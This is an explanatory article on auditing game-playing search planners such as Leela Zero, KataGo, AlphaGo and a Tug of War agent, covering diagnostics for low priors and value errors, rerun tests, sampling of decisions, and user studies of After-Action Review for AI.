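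Sometimes the prior at the root is only part of the explanation. In a position Spight suggested from an 1861 game, Leela Zero's network 258 gave the move B5 a prior of 70–80% and G3 about 7%. G3 got 43 of 10,000 simulations. But when xela played G3 and let the program search from there, G3's value was 46%, against 41% for B5.

The search first tried G3 at simulation 93 and gave White a 60% chance of winning, almost the same as its initial 59% for B5. G3's value then fell, partly because the search followed it with poor moves for Black. Six moves later, Black had a much better option at B1, but its prior was around 1% and network 258 never visited it. With a network called ELF, the same program first made 15 visits to the same poor continuation, then 994 to B1. So at least part of the problem was B1's low prior, deeper in the tree, even though G3's own low prior had looked like the cause.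 xela thought this was probably not a complete explanation.

Training can make such a blind spot worse. According to KataGo's documentation, if searches consistently undervalue a tactical move, the training data fills with examples of that move being rejected, and its prior can fall almost to zero. Priors can also drift more mildly without any error in the search. When two moves are equally good, the PUCT rule tends to give the one with the higher prior a share of visits above its prior, and the next network learns that inflated share.

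Since 2020, KataGo has directed half of its training noise towards moves whose priors are low but still higher than those of most legal moves. It also repeats a position more often in the training data when the search result differed sharply from the prior. The developers call the evidence for the first change only suggestive, but they count the second among their larger improvements. The chess program Lc0 has had similar trouble. According to its documentation, it misses tactics that are fairly shallow for its level of play.

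### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

The best-known case of a low-prior reply is move 78 in the fourth game of Lee Sedol's March 2016 match against AlphaGo. Lee had lost the first three games but won the fourth, playing white, by resignation after 180 moves, according to the match log in Hassabis (2016), *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. The log also notes that commentators singled out Lee's brilliant move and AlphaGo's mistake in reply. Google's account of the match puts the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

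That figure is almost certainly a prior, or something close to one. AlphaGo's policy network had learned to predict moves from human games, so it estimated how likely a person was to play the move, not how likely the move was to work. The low prior is the usual explanation for why AlphaGo failed to anticipate the move, and it is plausible for the search before move 77, when AlphaGo could have prepared for Lee's reply.

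The low prior doesn't explain what happened next. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes tweets in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and then "dived on move 87". Lee's stone was already on the board by move 79, so the search could no longer overlook it because of its low prior. Either the value network misjudged the positions that followed, or the search missed important later moves, perhaps because they had low priors too.

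*Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player who commented on the match, reviewed the game and became convinced that move 78 didn't work. If Redmond was right, 70% may have been a reasonable estimate until AlphaGo replied, and the serious errors were the choice of move 79 and the value estimates over the next eight moves.

To decide between these explanations, an auditor would need the visit count for move 78 during the search for move 77, and the priors, values and visit counts of AlphaGo's options at move 79. None of these accounts includes them. Hassabis's 70% also came from the value network alone, without the results of the quick games that AlphaGo averaged with the network's estimate.

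DeepMind seems to have at least partly blamed the priors. Hideki Kato, a Go programmer in the discussion that Yamashita started, recalled Hassabis saying in a talk that the team had later used "adversarial learning" to fill holes like this one in the policy network. beSUCCESS quoted David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, as saying after the game that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone".

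But a low prior doesn't always keep the search from finding a move. AlphaGo searched and played move 37 in the second game, even though Google gives the same 1-in-10,000 figure for that move.

### The best search value without the most visits

People who use these displays often ask why the program didn't play the move with the highest win rate. GreenAsJade's *In Lizzie, why is the "move the bot would chose" not the one with the highest percent?* discusses this question for Lizzie, a graphical interface for Leela Zero. One participant suggested treating the number of simulations as confidence in the win rate, so that a high win rate with few visits is a "maybe". That is a good first explanation, but another participant gave an example where the most-visited move wasn't among the top six by win rate.

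In such cases the search may have found a good move too late for its visits to catch up, or it may have found a problem with the favourite late. A participant in *How does LZ decide which move to play?* pointed out that the favourite must have looked better when the search had read it only as deeply as it has now read its rival. The rival may have a similar problem at the same depth, which the search hasn't reached yet, so switching to it could be a mistake.

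Playing the most-visited move protects against this but takes more time. In *LC0 and MultiPV*, gordonr (2023) asked about Lc0's choices, and another member explained that the program uses this rule, known as "robust child". gordonr accepted the reasoning but, on a set of test positions, had seen what looked like a long and unnecessary delay while the better move accumulated visits.

A lower confidence bound offers a compromise. The program takes each action's search value and subtracts a margin that depends on how much the evaluations vary and how many there are:

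bound = Q − z × s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the evaluations behind Q, N is the visit count, and z sets how cautious the rule is. The program plays the action with the highest bound. Take z = 3 and s = 0.15 for three actions.

| Action | Visits | Q | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| B | 200 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| C | 4 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

A program that picks the move with the most visits plays A, and one that picks the highest search value plays C. A program that picks the highest lower bound plays B, which has a better value than A and enough visits to make that difference believable.

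Leela Zero's version penalizes small samples heavily. In the trace, P18's bound after two visits is about −4,061, which can't be a probability but keeps the program from choosing the move on so little evidence. The printed bounds are close to those from Student's t distribution, the standard correction for small samples, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of error.

The rule made KataGo stronger by 100 Elo or more at similar numbers of visits, according to a 2019 post by KataGo's author quoted in *KataGo Parameters* (2023). A gain of 100 Elo is equivalent to winning about 64% of games against the older version. The rule brought no clear benefit in games played for training and may have made them worse.

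A lower confidence bound accounts only for the spread of the evaluations. If the network overrates every position in a branch by a similar amount, the spread is small and the bound is high. The formula also treats the evaluations as independent, but one network produces them all from closely related positions.

### A large gap between raw and search values

AutoGo's help text suggests comparing the raw value after a move with its search value, to find moves where the search changed the "gut instinct". In an extreme example from one of xela's ladder tests, Leela Zero's network 91 gave Black a 69% chance of winning near the end of a ladder, when Black's stones were about to be captured. Four simulations lowered this to 17%. After White's next move, the network alone gave White a 100% chance. A display of only search values would have hidden this serious fault in the raw value.

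The search value can be the wrong one instead. If the search follows poor replies for one side, its average will be too favourable to the other, as happened when network 45 misplayed a ladder. An auditor can check by recording the raw value at each step of the principal variation. A sudden jump at a capture points to a tactic that the network's earlier evaluations missed. A slow drift more likely means that the network misevaluates the whole type of position, or that the search and the network favour different strategies.

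David Wu described a fault of this second type in the 2017 mailing-list discussion. At the time, Leela combined a value network with quick games, as AlphaGo did. Wu constructed a position where a large white group was dead and Black was ahead by about five points. The quick games put White's chance of winning at 3–10%, but the value network put it at 90%. Wu guessed that the network averaged the points at stake and predicted the winner from that average. If White has a 20% chance of winning by 80 points and an 80% chance of losing by 5, White is ahead by 12 points on average but will probably lose.

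Some programs also adjust the network's values before averaging them. Since late 2020, KataGo has looked for errors the network repeats in similar local patterns within one search, and used them to correct its other evaluations. With this feature on, a gap between the raw and search values may partly come from the correction, even if the search found no surprising move.

### Visits scattered over many poor actions

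Leela Zero users call this pattern a "rash" because Lizzie marks searched moves with coloured spots. xela found a case by accidentally analysing the trace position two moves too early, this time with network 258. After Black's P18, the network gave White a 76% chance of winning, and that figure became the first-play value for each White reply. The search tried O19, and the estimate fell to 58%. The first-play value also fell, but it was still high compared with the search results.

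For about 20 simulations, the visits went to O19 and one other reply. Then the search found good answers to both, and the two replies' values dropped below the first-play value of the untried moves. The search moved on to J17, which looked good for four simulations before it failed too. At simulation 27 it tried another move, and it continued this way around the board.

Scattered visits can also mean that many actions are about equally good, as is common at the start of a game, or that someone has turned on root noise or a high policy temperature. The values help distinguish these cases. If the first-play value is responsible, the values of the tried moves have dropped below it, whereas the values of equally good actions stay close together and don't drop as visits accumulate. In xela's example, the scattered visits showed that the raw value of 76% had been much too high for White.

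### Rerunning the search

An auditor can often distinguish between explanations by changing one thing and searching again. KataGo's analysis engine allows most of these changes in a single query.

| Change | KataGo control | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add visits | `maxVisits` | Whether the visit counts simply hadn't caught up |
| Force or forbid an action | `allowMoves`, `avoidMoves` | Whether a neglected action improves when searched |
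| Flatten the priors | `rootPolicyTemperature` above 1 | Whether the root prior was holding the action back |
| Raise the first-play value | `rootFpuReductionMax` at 0 | Whether untried actions were starting too low |
| Swap the network | A different network file | Whether the result depends on this network |
| Change the seed | Repeated runs with a cleared cache | Whether the result depends on chance |

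It's best to begin with a few unchanged repeats, to measure the normal variation.

Adding visits works well when a good action has already started to rise, but it is a poor test for blind spots. In the ladder position where network 45 abandoned the correct move, xela ran the search for a million simulations. The wrong move got 967,909 visits and the correct one got 13,831. Another forum member, ez4u, ran network 266 for 1.3 million simulations in a position where Black could rescue a stone from a ladder, and only three of those simulations tried the rescue.

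Forcing the neglected action is much quicker. When ez4u played the rescuing move, White's win rate dropped within 2,000 simulations. Gomoto (2019) reported a similar case from a standard opening sequence in *Find the best move (AI will be no help)*. KataGo valued an overlooked move about four points above the usual choice, but only after someone played out the variations.

The auditor should also force the favourite and give both actions the same number of visits, so that the comparison is fair. If the neglected action then has the better value, the original search allocated its visits badly. If its value is still lower, the action may be bad, or the search may also be neglecting an important move later in the line. The auditor can test for the second possibility by forcing later moves. In Spight's position, for example, this could mean forcing B1 after G3 and checking whether G3's value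 rises.

Flattening the priors tests all the neglected actions at once. If one action has a prior of 90% and another 0.008%, their ratio is 11,250 to 1. A policy temperature of 2 reduces that to its square root, about 106 to 1. But KataGo's temperature setting applies only at the root, so it wouldn't help with a low prior several moves later.

*Widening Leela Zero's search* (2019) proposes a more forceful option, which is to give every legal move 10, 20 or 100 visits before the ordinary search begins. With 300 legal moves, even 10 visits each takes 3,000 simulations. The aim was better analysis, even if play became slightly weaker. Pascutto had already tried setting a minimum probability for each move in Leela, without success, but an auditor doesn't need the rerun to play well.

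When xela replaced network 157 in the original trace with the stronger network 258, visits to the key position after N19 rose from 34 to 69 out of 100. The search also stopped exploring the inferior O18 line by simulation 7, whereas with the older network it had returned to that line until simulation 40. Another member, jlt, followed the new search in *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* and found that it mostly explored one line deeply before moving to the next, occasionally returning to earlier branches.

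A network swap changes every prior and every value in the tree, so it can't show whether the priors or the values made the difference. In Spight's position, ELF gave G3 a prior of about 10%, compared with 7% for network 258. ELF's search began visiting G3 heavily after about 2,000 simulations and visited only G3 from simulation 4,319 onwards. xela doubted that a difference of three percentage points in the prior could explain this but couldn't rule it out. A programmer could find out by building a hybrid that takes its priors from one network and its values from the other.

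When two networks disagree, either or both may be wrong. *On the accuracy of winrates* describes a position in which ELF gave Black a 1% chance of winning and Leela Zero gave 25%. Black won 22% of 170 games played from that position, which is close to Leela Zero's estimate and too far above ELF's to be explained by luck. But Leela Zero played both sides, and the result might have been closer to ELF's estimate if ELF had played.

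Changing the seed can matter a great deal or hardly at all. For G3, other seeds raised the visits from 43 to just over 60, so bad luck wasn't the main problem. The seed mattered more for AlphaGo's move 37. In 2016 Ingo Althöfer ran another Go program, Crazy Stone, 20 times on the position, and it chose AlphaGo's move in three of the runs. It chose the move only when the search switched to it fairly early and then stayed with it. An auditor who ran the program once would probably have concluded that it couldn't find the move.

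### What a rerun can establish

If an auditor changes one setting and the planner reliably chooses a different action, the original choice depended on that setting, at least in that position and with everything else unchanged. This doesn't show that the setting was at fault. A flatter policy, a higher first-play value or a hundred times more visits might each lead the planner to choose an action with a low prior. All three results are compatible with a prior that was too low, but also with a reasonable prior and inaccurate value estimates for the first few positions.

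A rerun also doesn't show that the new choice is better. xela wasn't convinced that B5 was a mistake in the 1861 game. The players had used no komi, the points White normally receives for moving second, while the analysis that preferred G3 assumed a komi of 7.5. Without komi, KataGo put Black eight or nine points ahead and rated both moves as winning. An auditor needs evidence from outside the search, such as a solved position, to call the original choice an error.

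A diagnosis is more convincing when it accounts for several results that would otherwise be hard to explain. In 2017 Wu examined a position that Black had clearly won but where Leela's quick games gave White about a 60% chance. As Wu added stones one at a time to settle each local fight, the estimate fell to 10%. Even that was too high, because White had no legal way to save the remaining group. Adding a white stone at one point inside the group lowered the estimate to 3%, but adding a black stone there instead raised it to 20%, even though an extra black stone normally helps Black. Wu concluded that the quick games allowed suicide, a move in which a player fills the last free point of their own stones and loses them, although Leela's interface didn't permit it. The black stone had moved Black closer to a suicide that would let White's group live, and the white stone had ruled that suicide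 out. Wu reached this explanation after seeing the results, so a correct prediction in a fresh position would have been stronger evidence. Pascutto replied that the program shouldn't be doing this and that he would try to confirm it.

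## Choosing decisions and reviewing them in a fixed order

The reruns in the previous section start from a decision that someone already found suspicious. But one game of Go can require more than a hundred decisions from each player, and a test of a new network may cover hundreds of games. An auditor can examine only a few of these decisions, so the faults they find depend partly on how they choose.

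### Ranking the choice points

The easiest place to start is a graph of the planner's predicted chance of winning after each move, with every value given from the same player's point of view. A sudden drop means either that the planner has just made a mistake or that its earlier estimates were too high. The decision responsible often comes several moves before the drop. In AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol, the value network's estimate didn't fall until eight moves after AlphaGo's reply to Lee's famous move. An auditor who opened only the position at the drop would miss that reply, so it's worth also opening the several decisions before each drop.

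*Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) added a timeline view to the tree interface for Tug of War. In this game, two programs buy buildings that produce troops, and each tries to destroy one of the other's two bases within 40 rounds. The timeline has four charts. One tracks the health of the bases, two track the troops in the game's two lanes, and the fourth uses a column of dots at each choice point to show the predicted win probabilities of the available actions. The health and troop charts come from the game itself, so they can reveal trouble even when the network's estimates are wrong.

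If the dots in a column are far apart, the choice of action matters a lot, at least according to the network. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, turn this idea into a formula:

criticality = best action value − average action value

They call a state critical if, according to the action values, acting at random there would be worse than acting well by more than a chosen threshold. They also tried measuring how strongly the policy concentrates on a few actions, but found the action values more reliable.

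Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of the action values instead. They point out that if all actions count equally, the variance can be high in situations most people wouldn't consider critical. On a straight, empty road, for example, the values vary widely because a driver who suddenly turned the wheel could hit a wall. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it.

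Weighting makes a big difference in Go, where most legal moves in any given position are bad. Three invented choice points, X, Y and Z, have ten actions each. At X, two actions have values of 0.60 and 0.58 and priors of 0.50 and 0.48, and the other eight are blunders with values of 0.10. At Y, one action has a value of 0.60 and a prior of 0.40, and the other nine have values of 0.30. Z has the same values as Y, but the best action's prior is only 0.01.

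| Choice point | Best minus plain average | Best minus prior-weighted average | Prior-weighted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Y | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Z | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The plain formula puts X at the top, although the planner will almost certainly play one of the two good moves. The weighted standard deviation puts Z at the bottom, although the network gives the only good move there almost no probability. The middle column gives the order an auditor probably wants, but it requires a value for every action, and the search has none for actions it never tried. The auditor can fill the gaps by running the network once on the position after each untried action. Using the first-play value instead would make the ranking depend on a constant chosen by the programmer.

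Disagreement between the prior and the search is easier to find, because the log already contains both. The simplest check flags every choice point where the most-visited action isn't the one with the highest prior. In the ladder test, this would have caught the error in Leela Zero's network 57, where the search overturned the prior's first choice. Another method is needed for errors that the prior and search share, as in network 157, where the losing move had both the highest prior and the most visits.

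High-ranking decisions also tend to cluster. For example, ten consecutive moves in one fight may all rank highly. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by recording 10,000 time steps of a simulated car, keeping the most critical 10%, and sorting those into ten groups of similar states. They then showed people only the most critical state from each group.

In their test, 60 people judged two driving programs with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 time steps and one per 640. The slightly worse program failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled. People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to say they would take control from the worse program. People who had watched a one-minute drive or seen random states showed no such difference. People can therefore learn more about a system from ten well-chosen decisions than from ten random ones, at least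 when they want a quick impression.

### Won games and random samples

The games the planner lost are a natural place to begin. Studying losses seems worthwhile for people learning chess. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that, among 3,000 players on the website Lichess, later performance against human opponents rose with the number of lost games a player had analysed, but not with the number of won games.

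An auditor who reviews only lost games will miss faults that no opponent exploited. A planner can badly overrate a type of position and still win every time, because its opponents don't know how to exploit the error or because it recovers later. A stronger opponent, or one that looks for weaknesses, may later expose the fault.

Reviewing only lost games also gives a distorted picture of the planner's confidence. Suppose it predicts an 80% chance of winning at one choice point in each of 100 games, and wins 80 of them. Its predictions are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it wins. But someone who opened only the 20 losses would see 20 confident predictions, each followed by a loss, and might conclude that the value network was overconfident.

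Adding wins solves this problem, but win-probability drops, spread, criticality and disagreement all still depend on the networks under audit. If a network's outputs wrongly indicate that nothing is at stake in a position, the position will rank low. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car that doesn't treat stopping at a red light as critical. They hoped people would notice when such a state was missing from the list. But when they tested 72 people on the video game Pong, leaving out a critical state had no significant effect on stated trust in the program, whereas showing a wrong action lowered it sharply.

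Random samples cover the cases that every ranking misses. If a fault affects a fraction f of choice points, the chance that n random picks include at least one example is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 95% chance requires 59 picks for a fault that affects 5% of choice points, and 299 for one that affects 1%. The picks should come from different games where possible, since neighbouring positions often share a fault.

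A reasonable plan is to review some high-ranking decisions and some random ones, and to record how each was chosen. The auditor can estimate how common a fault is only from the random ones. The auditor should draw the whole sample before opening any of it, to avoid replacing dull positions with interesting ones.

### After-Action Review for AI

Two people who open the same decision may look at different things and reach different verdicts. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues warned in 2021 that assessments of the same agent could vary widely just because people had no common procedure. When Oregon State University researchers let people explore the Tug of War tools however they liked, some found many more errors than others, according to the university's December 2021 article *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*.

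The researchers' solution came from the US Army, which developed after-action reviews in the 1970s to debrief soldiers. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted the method to AI systems that make a series of decisions. A facilitator first explains the task and the system's objective. For each decision, the reviewer then goes through four steps:

1. Predict what the system will do.
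2. Describe what it actually did.
3. Explain why, with the help of the search tree.
4. Record the lesson, including what should change.

After the last decision, the reviewer also writes down what they learned from the whole set.

The order matters because reviewers can easily find reasons for a choice once they have seen it, especially with a 99% win probability printed next to it. A prediction written beforehand gives them something to compare the choice with. For a Go or chess planner, a reviewer could hide all the overlays, write down a move and a rough chance of winning, and then reveal the planner's move, the numbers for each action and finally the search tree. The recorded lesson is most useful if it names a test, such as rerunning the search with a particular reply forced.

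### One extra marine

Tabatabai and colleagues extended the review to three levels, so that it also covers the choice of which decisions to inspect. They illustrate it with a hypothetical user, Jane, who knows strategy games but not AI and wants to find out why the agent lost. The agent's behaviour comes from a real trained system, but the example doesn't test how well real people can use the method.

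At the episode level, Jane looks at the timeline of the whole game. The enemy starts building up more troops in the bottom lane around choice point 11, and the agent's base in that lane starts losing health at choice point 13. She notes that the agent may have missed the threat.

At the decision level, she finds that the enemy bought nine marines at choice point 11, but the agent had predicted a single unit of another type. She predicts that the agent will respond in the bottom lane. She then watches the replay and sees the agent buy something in the top lane instead.

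At the explanation level, she opens the search tree for choice point 12. Most of the actions have predicted win probabilities between 98% and 99%, regardless of lane. The agent considered defending the bottom lane, but it seems to have badly underestimated how urgent that was.

Jane's review suggests that the agent lost the game at choice point 12, but criticality would have ranked that decision close to the bottom because nearly all the values were within one percentage point of each other. Jane found it through the charts of base health and troops.

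Jane then returns to the timeline because the predicted win probabilities start to swing wildly at choice point 13. In the tree, the top action has a 98.7% chance of winning and the second has 0.5%, although they differ only in that the top action buys one more marine, the weakest unit in the game. She labels the problem "Very similar actions, very different outcomes" and suggests that the transition model is too sensitive to marine purchases.

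The numbers are suspicious, but they don't show that the transition model is at fault. The network that evaluates the predicted states could have caused the jump, or the jump could be accurate, since one marine might decide the game in a very close battle. To tell these explanations apart, Jane would need to compare the two predicted states and check what the extra marine changed.

### The 2022 experiment

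Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found practical benefits from after-action reviews of human decisions. To test whether the AI version also works, they ran a controlled experiment with 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They assigned each person by coin flip to work with the review procedure (33 people) or without it (32).

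Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to run the sessions by video call. *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans* (Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes how they ran them, with quiz questions during the tutorial and a live dashboard for spotting anyone who had stopped working.

Everyone watched the same game, which they knew the agent would lose, and examined the same two decisions, at choice points 8 and 15. The researchers chose these decisions because each contained five known faults. Half of the ten faults were in the predicted states and half in the estimated chances of winning. Participants had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision.

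Both groups predicted the agent's action and then described what it did. The review group also wrote down why they thought the agent had done it and what they would change. Both groups then opened the same search tree and marked anything that looked wrong. For each problem, the review group had to say what was wrong, why it happened and what should change, and could add a label of their own. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the comparison group could move around the tree freely.

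A participant earned one point for marking a fault's location and up to one more for describing it. Recall is the share of available points a participant earned. Precision is the participant's score divided by the number of problems they reported.

| Average per participant | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten faults | 0.233 | 0.080 |
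| Recall, faults in predicted states | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, faults in win estimates | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The differences in recall are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for better precision is weaker (p = 0.046). Still, people who report twice as many problems usually become less accurate, and the review group didn't. A second report of the same fault counted as a report but earned no extra points, so precision below 20% doesn't mean that over 80% of the reports were false alarms.

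Mean recall rose about threefold with the review, from 0.080 to 0.233, which is a better measure of how much more people found than the reported odds ratio of 5.889. Khanna and colleagues describe that ratio as people being almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but it compares odds rather than probabilities. Odds are the chance of finding a fault divided by the chance of missing it. If 10% of one group find a fault, their odds are 1 to 9. Odds six times as high are 6 to 9, which means that 40% find it, or four times as many people. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio gives 86%, which is less than twice as many.

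Both groups in the experiment saw the same tree and made predictions first, so the results can't show whether the tree or the predictions helped. The benefit must have come from some combination of the extra questions, the labels and the row-by-row order, or from the additional time the review group spent on both decisions. Within that group, people who used labels about AI, arithmetic or the game tended to score higher, but better reviewers may have written better labels.

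The faults were also easier to see than they would be in a real audit. All ten came from the agent's own errors, but people in pilot sessions had rarely spotted the subtle ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of them. In one case, they edited a predicted state to show 21 marines where there should have been no more than four. Nobody in the comparison group found the tenth fault, which Khanna and colleagues say needed no editing. Each side took the same actions in the top lane across three branches of the tree, but one branch had one marine fewer there than the other two.

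Participants also had less to examine than an auditor would. The tree showed only 5 of the 20 actions the agent had searched, and the researchers had made sure that this part contained every fault. Both decisions had faults, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers would wrongly judge a sound decision faulty.

Even with all this help, the review group earned less than a quarter of the available points. If a reviewer recognizes a fault 23% of the time, an auditor needs to sample about 255 random decisions to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of them, compared with 59 if the reviewer always recognized it. A second reviewer would help, though probably less than if the two missed faults independently, because people tend to miss the same subtle errors.

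### Whether explanations improve judgement

Unlike the 2022 experiment, some newer studies include a group that receives no explanation. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. One group also saw generated images of how the surroundings would have needed to look for the robot to act correctly. This group identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others, and took no longer.

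This is the strongest recent evidence that showing a system's expectations can help people diagnose its failures. The task suited the method, though, because each failure had one cause, participants chose it from short lists, and the images could show directly what had changed. The explanations also increased people's trust, even though everyone had just watched the robot fail four times.

Towers, Du and colleagues got much less encouraging results in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained agents to pursue four goals in the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

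| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the video and the description of the next action nearly the same for understanding, but they were right almost twice as often with the video. With the description, people who felt "very confident" were right only 20.8% of the time. Of the four, the expected rewards are closest to a planner's value estimates. They helped mainly with one goal, losing a life as fast as possible, which people could recognize because its rewards were negative.

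The two explanations that looked further ahead did best, and Singh and colleagues' images also helped by showing what the agent expected. This gives some reason to show an auditor the positions a planner predicts as well as the priors and values for its next action. None of these studies tested a display of priors and visit counts, so the case for one is still based more on argument than on experiments.

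An auditor also shouldn't choose a display because people say they like it. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports average ratings of 4.63 for how well its explanations helped people understand the agents and 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act accordingly. Given Towers and colleagues' findings, such ratings are weak evidence that people could use the explanations to find an error.

Misplaced confidence can lead people to accept a system's mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied judgements about tutoring, people made more mistakes when they saw a wrong AI suggestion than when they saw none, whether the suggestion came as a bare label, with written reasons or with highlighted text. With the bare label, tutors followed the wrong suggestion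 66% of the time and online participants 76%. However, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) found that even beginners at the strategy game Diplomacy did not blindly follow an AI's advice.

A step-by-step procedure helps only under some conditions. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), He, Hemmer and colleagues asked 233 people to check factual claims with AI advice. Working through each claim in parts helped people when the advice was misleading, but it didn't improve their results overall. When the researchers also asked them to reflect on how useful each supporting document was, the results got worse, probably because of the extra mental effort. Khanna and colleagues found no significant increase in reported workload from their review, but more than a fifth of participants didn't complete that questionnaire. Anyone who adds questions to the review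 should check that people still find more faults.

The display can also show too much. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the lines chess engines recommend are often too demanding for most players to follow. Tabatabai and colleagues' interface deals with this by collapsing most of the tree and summarizing the selected action in a sentence. Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, instead let people replay a task from the human's and the AI's points of view and ask a language model questions. They also cite earlier work in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not always accurate, so an auditor would still need to check the model's answers against the log.

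Offering fewer actions is another way to reduce the load. The system in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) uses an AI agent's action values to select a smaller set for a person to choose from. This may help someone act, but it is risky in an audit because the reviewer would not see a good action that the value network underrates. A collapsed list is safer if the reviewer can still open every row.

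An auditing team can measure how much its reviewers over-rely or under-rely on the planner by giving them a mix of decisions known to be faulty and decisions verified as sound, without saying which are which. Over-reliance is the share of faulty decisions they accept, and under-reliance is the share of sound ones they reject. The team can also test whether seeing the tree helps, which the 2022 experiment could not do, by showing all reviewers the position and the planner's action but only half of them the tree.

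## Checking predicted states and turning findings into tests

Half of the faults in the After-Action Review experiment were errors in the game states that the agent predicted, such as a lane with far too many marines. Checking a predicted state against the rules of the game is much easier than judging whether the agent chose the best action. Researchers at Oregon State University tried this in two studies of their Tug of War agent. In 2021, the agent's developers searched its search trees for impossible states, and in 2022 the researchers turned such findings into database queries.

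### The game and the agent

In Tug of War, each player has one base in the top lane and one in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, both players pick a lane and buy buildings for it. Each building then produces one unit per round, which walks towards the enemy base and fights whatever it meets. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. Players can also save up for as many as three pylons, which raise their income. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

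Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe an agent that sees the game as a list of readable quantities. These include the health of each base, the buildings each player owns, the agent's unspent money, and the number of troops of each type in each quarter of a lane. The agent has three learned components:

- An action ranker scores the possible purchases, of which there can be tens of thousands, so that the search can ignore most of them.
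- A transition model predicts the state 30 seconds later from the current state and both players' purchases.
- A state evaluator estimates the chance of winning from a state, split by which base will fall.

The ranker and the evaluator are one network, trained by self-play for two days. The evaluator returns the value of the best-ranked action. An error in this network can therefore keep a good purchase out of the tree and also distort the values of the purchases that remain. The transition model is a separate network, so its errors can be independent of the evaluator's.

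At the root, the search combines the agent's 20 top-ranked purchases with 10 for the opponent and predicts 200 states. From each of those states, it combines five purchases for the agent with three for the opponent, which adds 3,000 states, one minute into the future. It then picks a purchase by minimax, which assumes the opponent makes its best reply. This agent has no visit counts or averages, and a single wrong state can determine the value of a purchase.

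### Why the rules are enough

Lam and colleagues thought their agent was probably better than most people with some experience of the game, so a reviewer who disagrees with one of its purchases may well be wrong. But a base in Tug of War can never regain health, so a prediction that shows one doing so is wrong regardless of which purchase is best. The reviewer also doesn't need to follow the whole tree, because if the search procedure is sound, a bad choice must come from a learned component, and a person can check that component's outputs one at a time.

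Checking predictions against the game's rules only catches impossible ones. If the transition model predicts that a base will lose 100 health and it actually loses 900, the prediction is wrong but breaks no rule. An auditor can find that kind of error by replaying the same purchases from the same state in the real game. This takes several replays, because the damage in each fight is partly random while the transition model predicts a single outcome.

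### Four hours with 13 lost games

The reviewers in 2021 were three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers. Together they spent about four hours, over several sessions, reviewing 13 games the agent had lost. They soon stopped examining the early choice points, where almost every action had the same predicted chance of winning. Instead they opened choice points just before that chance dropped suddenly, or where it varied a lot between actions. Four of their findings clearly contradict the rules.

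| What the agent predicted | Why it is impossible |
|---|---|
| Its bottom base is almost destroyed at choice point 39 but has more health at 40 | Bases never regain health |
| The opponent has two immortals on the field | The opponent owns no building that produces them |
| Both players buy only in the top lane, but different purchases there lead to different numbers of marines in the bottom lane | Purchases in one lane don't affect the other |
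| Its base falls at choice point 26, but play continues to 27 with some chance of winning | The game ends when a base falls |

The last fault can make a losing line look better than one in which the agent survives, because minimax carries the impossible state's value back to the root. Lam and colleagues list it as an evaluator error but add that the tree-building code may be the cause. The predicted health was only approximately zero, so the code didn't treat the game as over. A programmer could fix that without retraining anything.

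A fifth finding is less certain because the predictions are suspicious but break no rule. Two nearly identical lines of play led to very similar states, yet the evaluator predicted that the enemy's top base would fall in one and its bottom base in the other.

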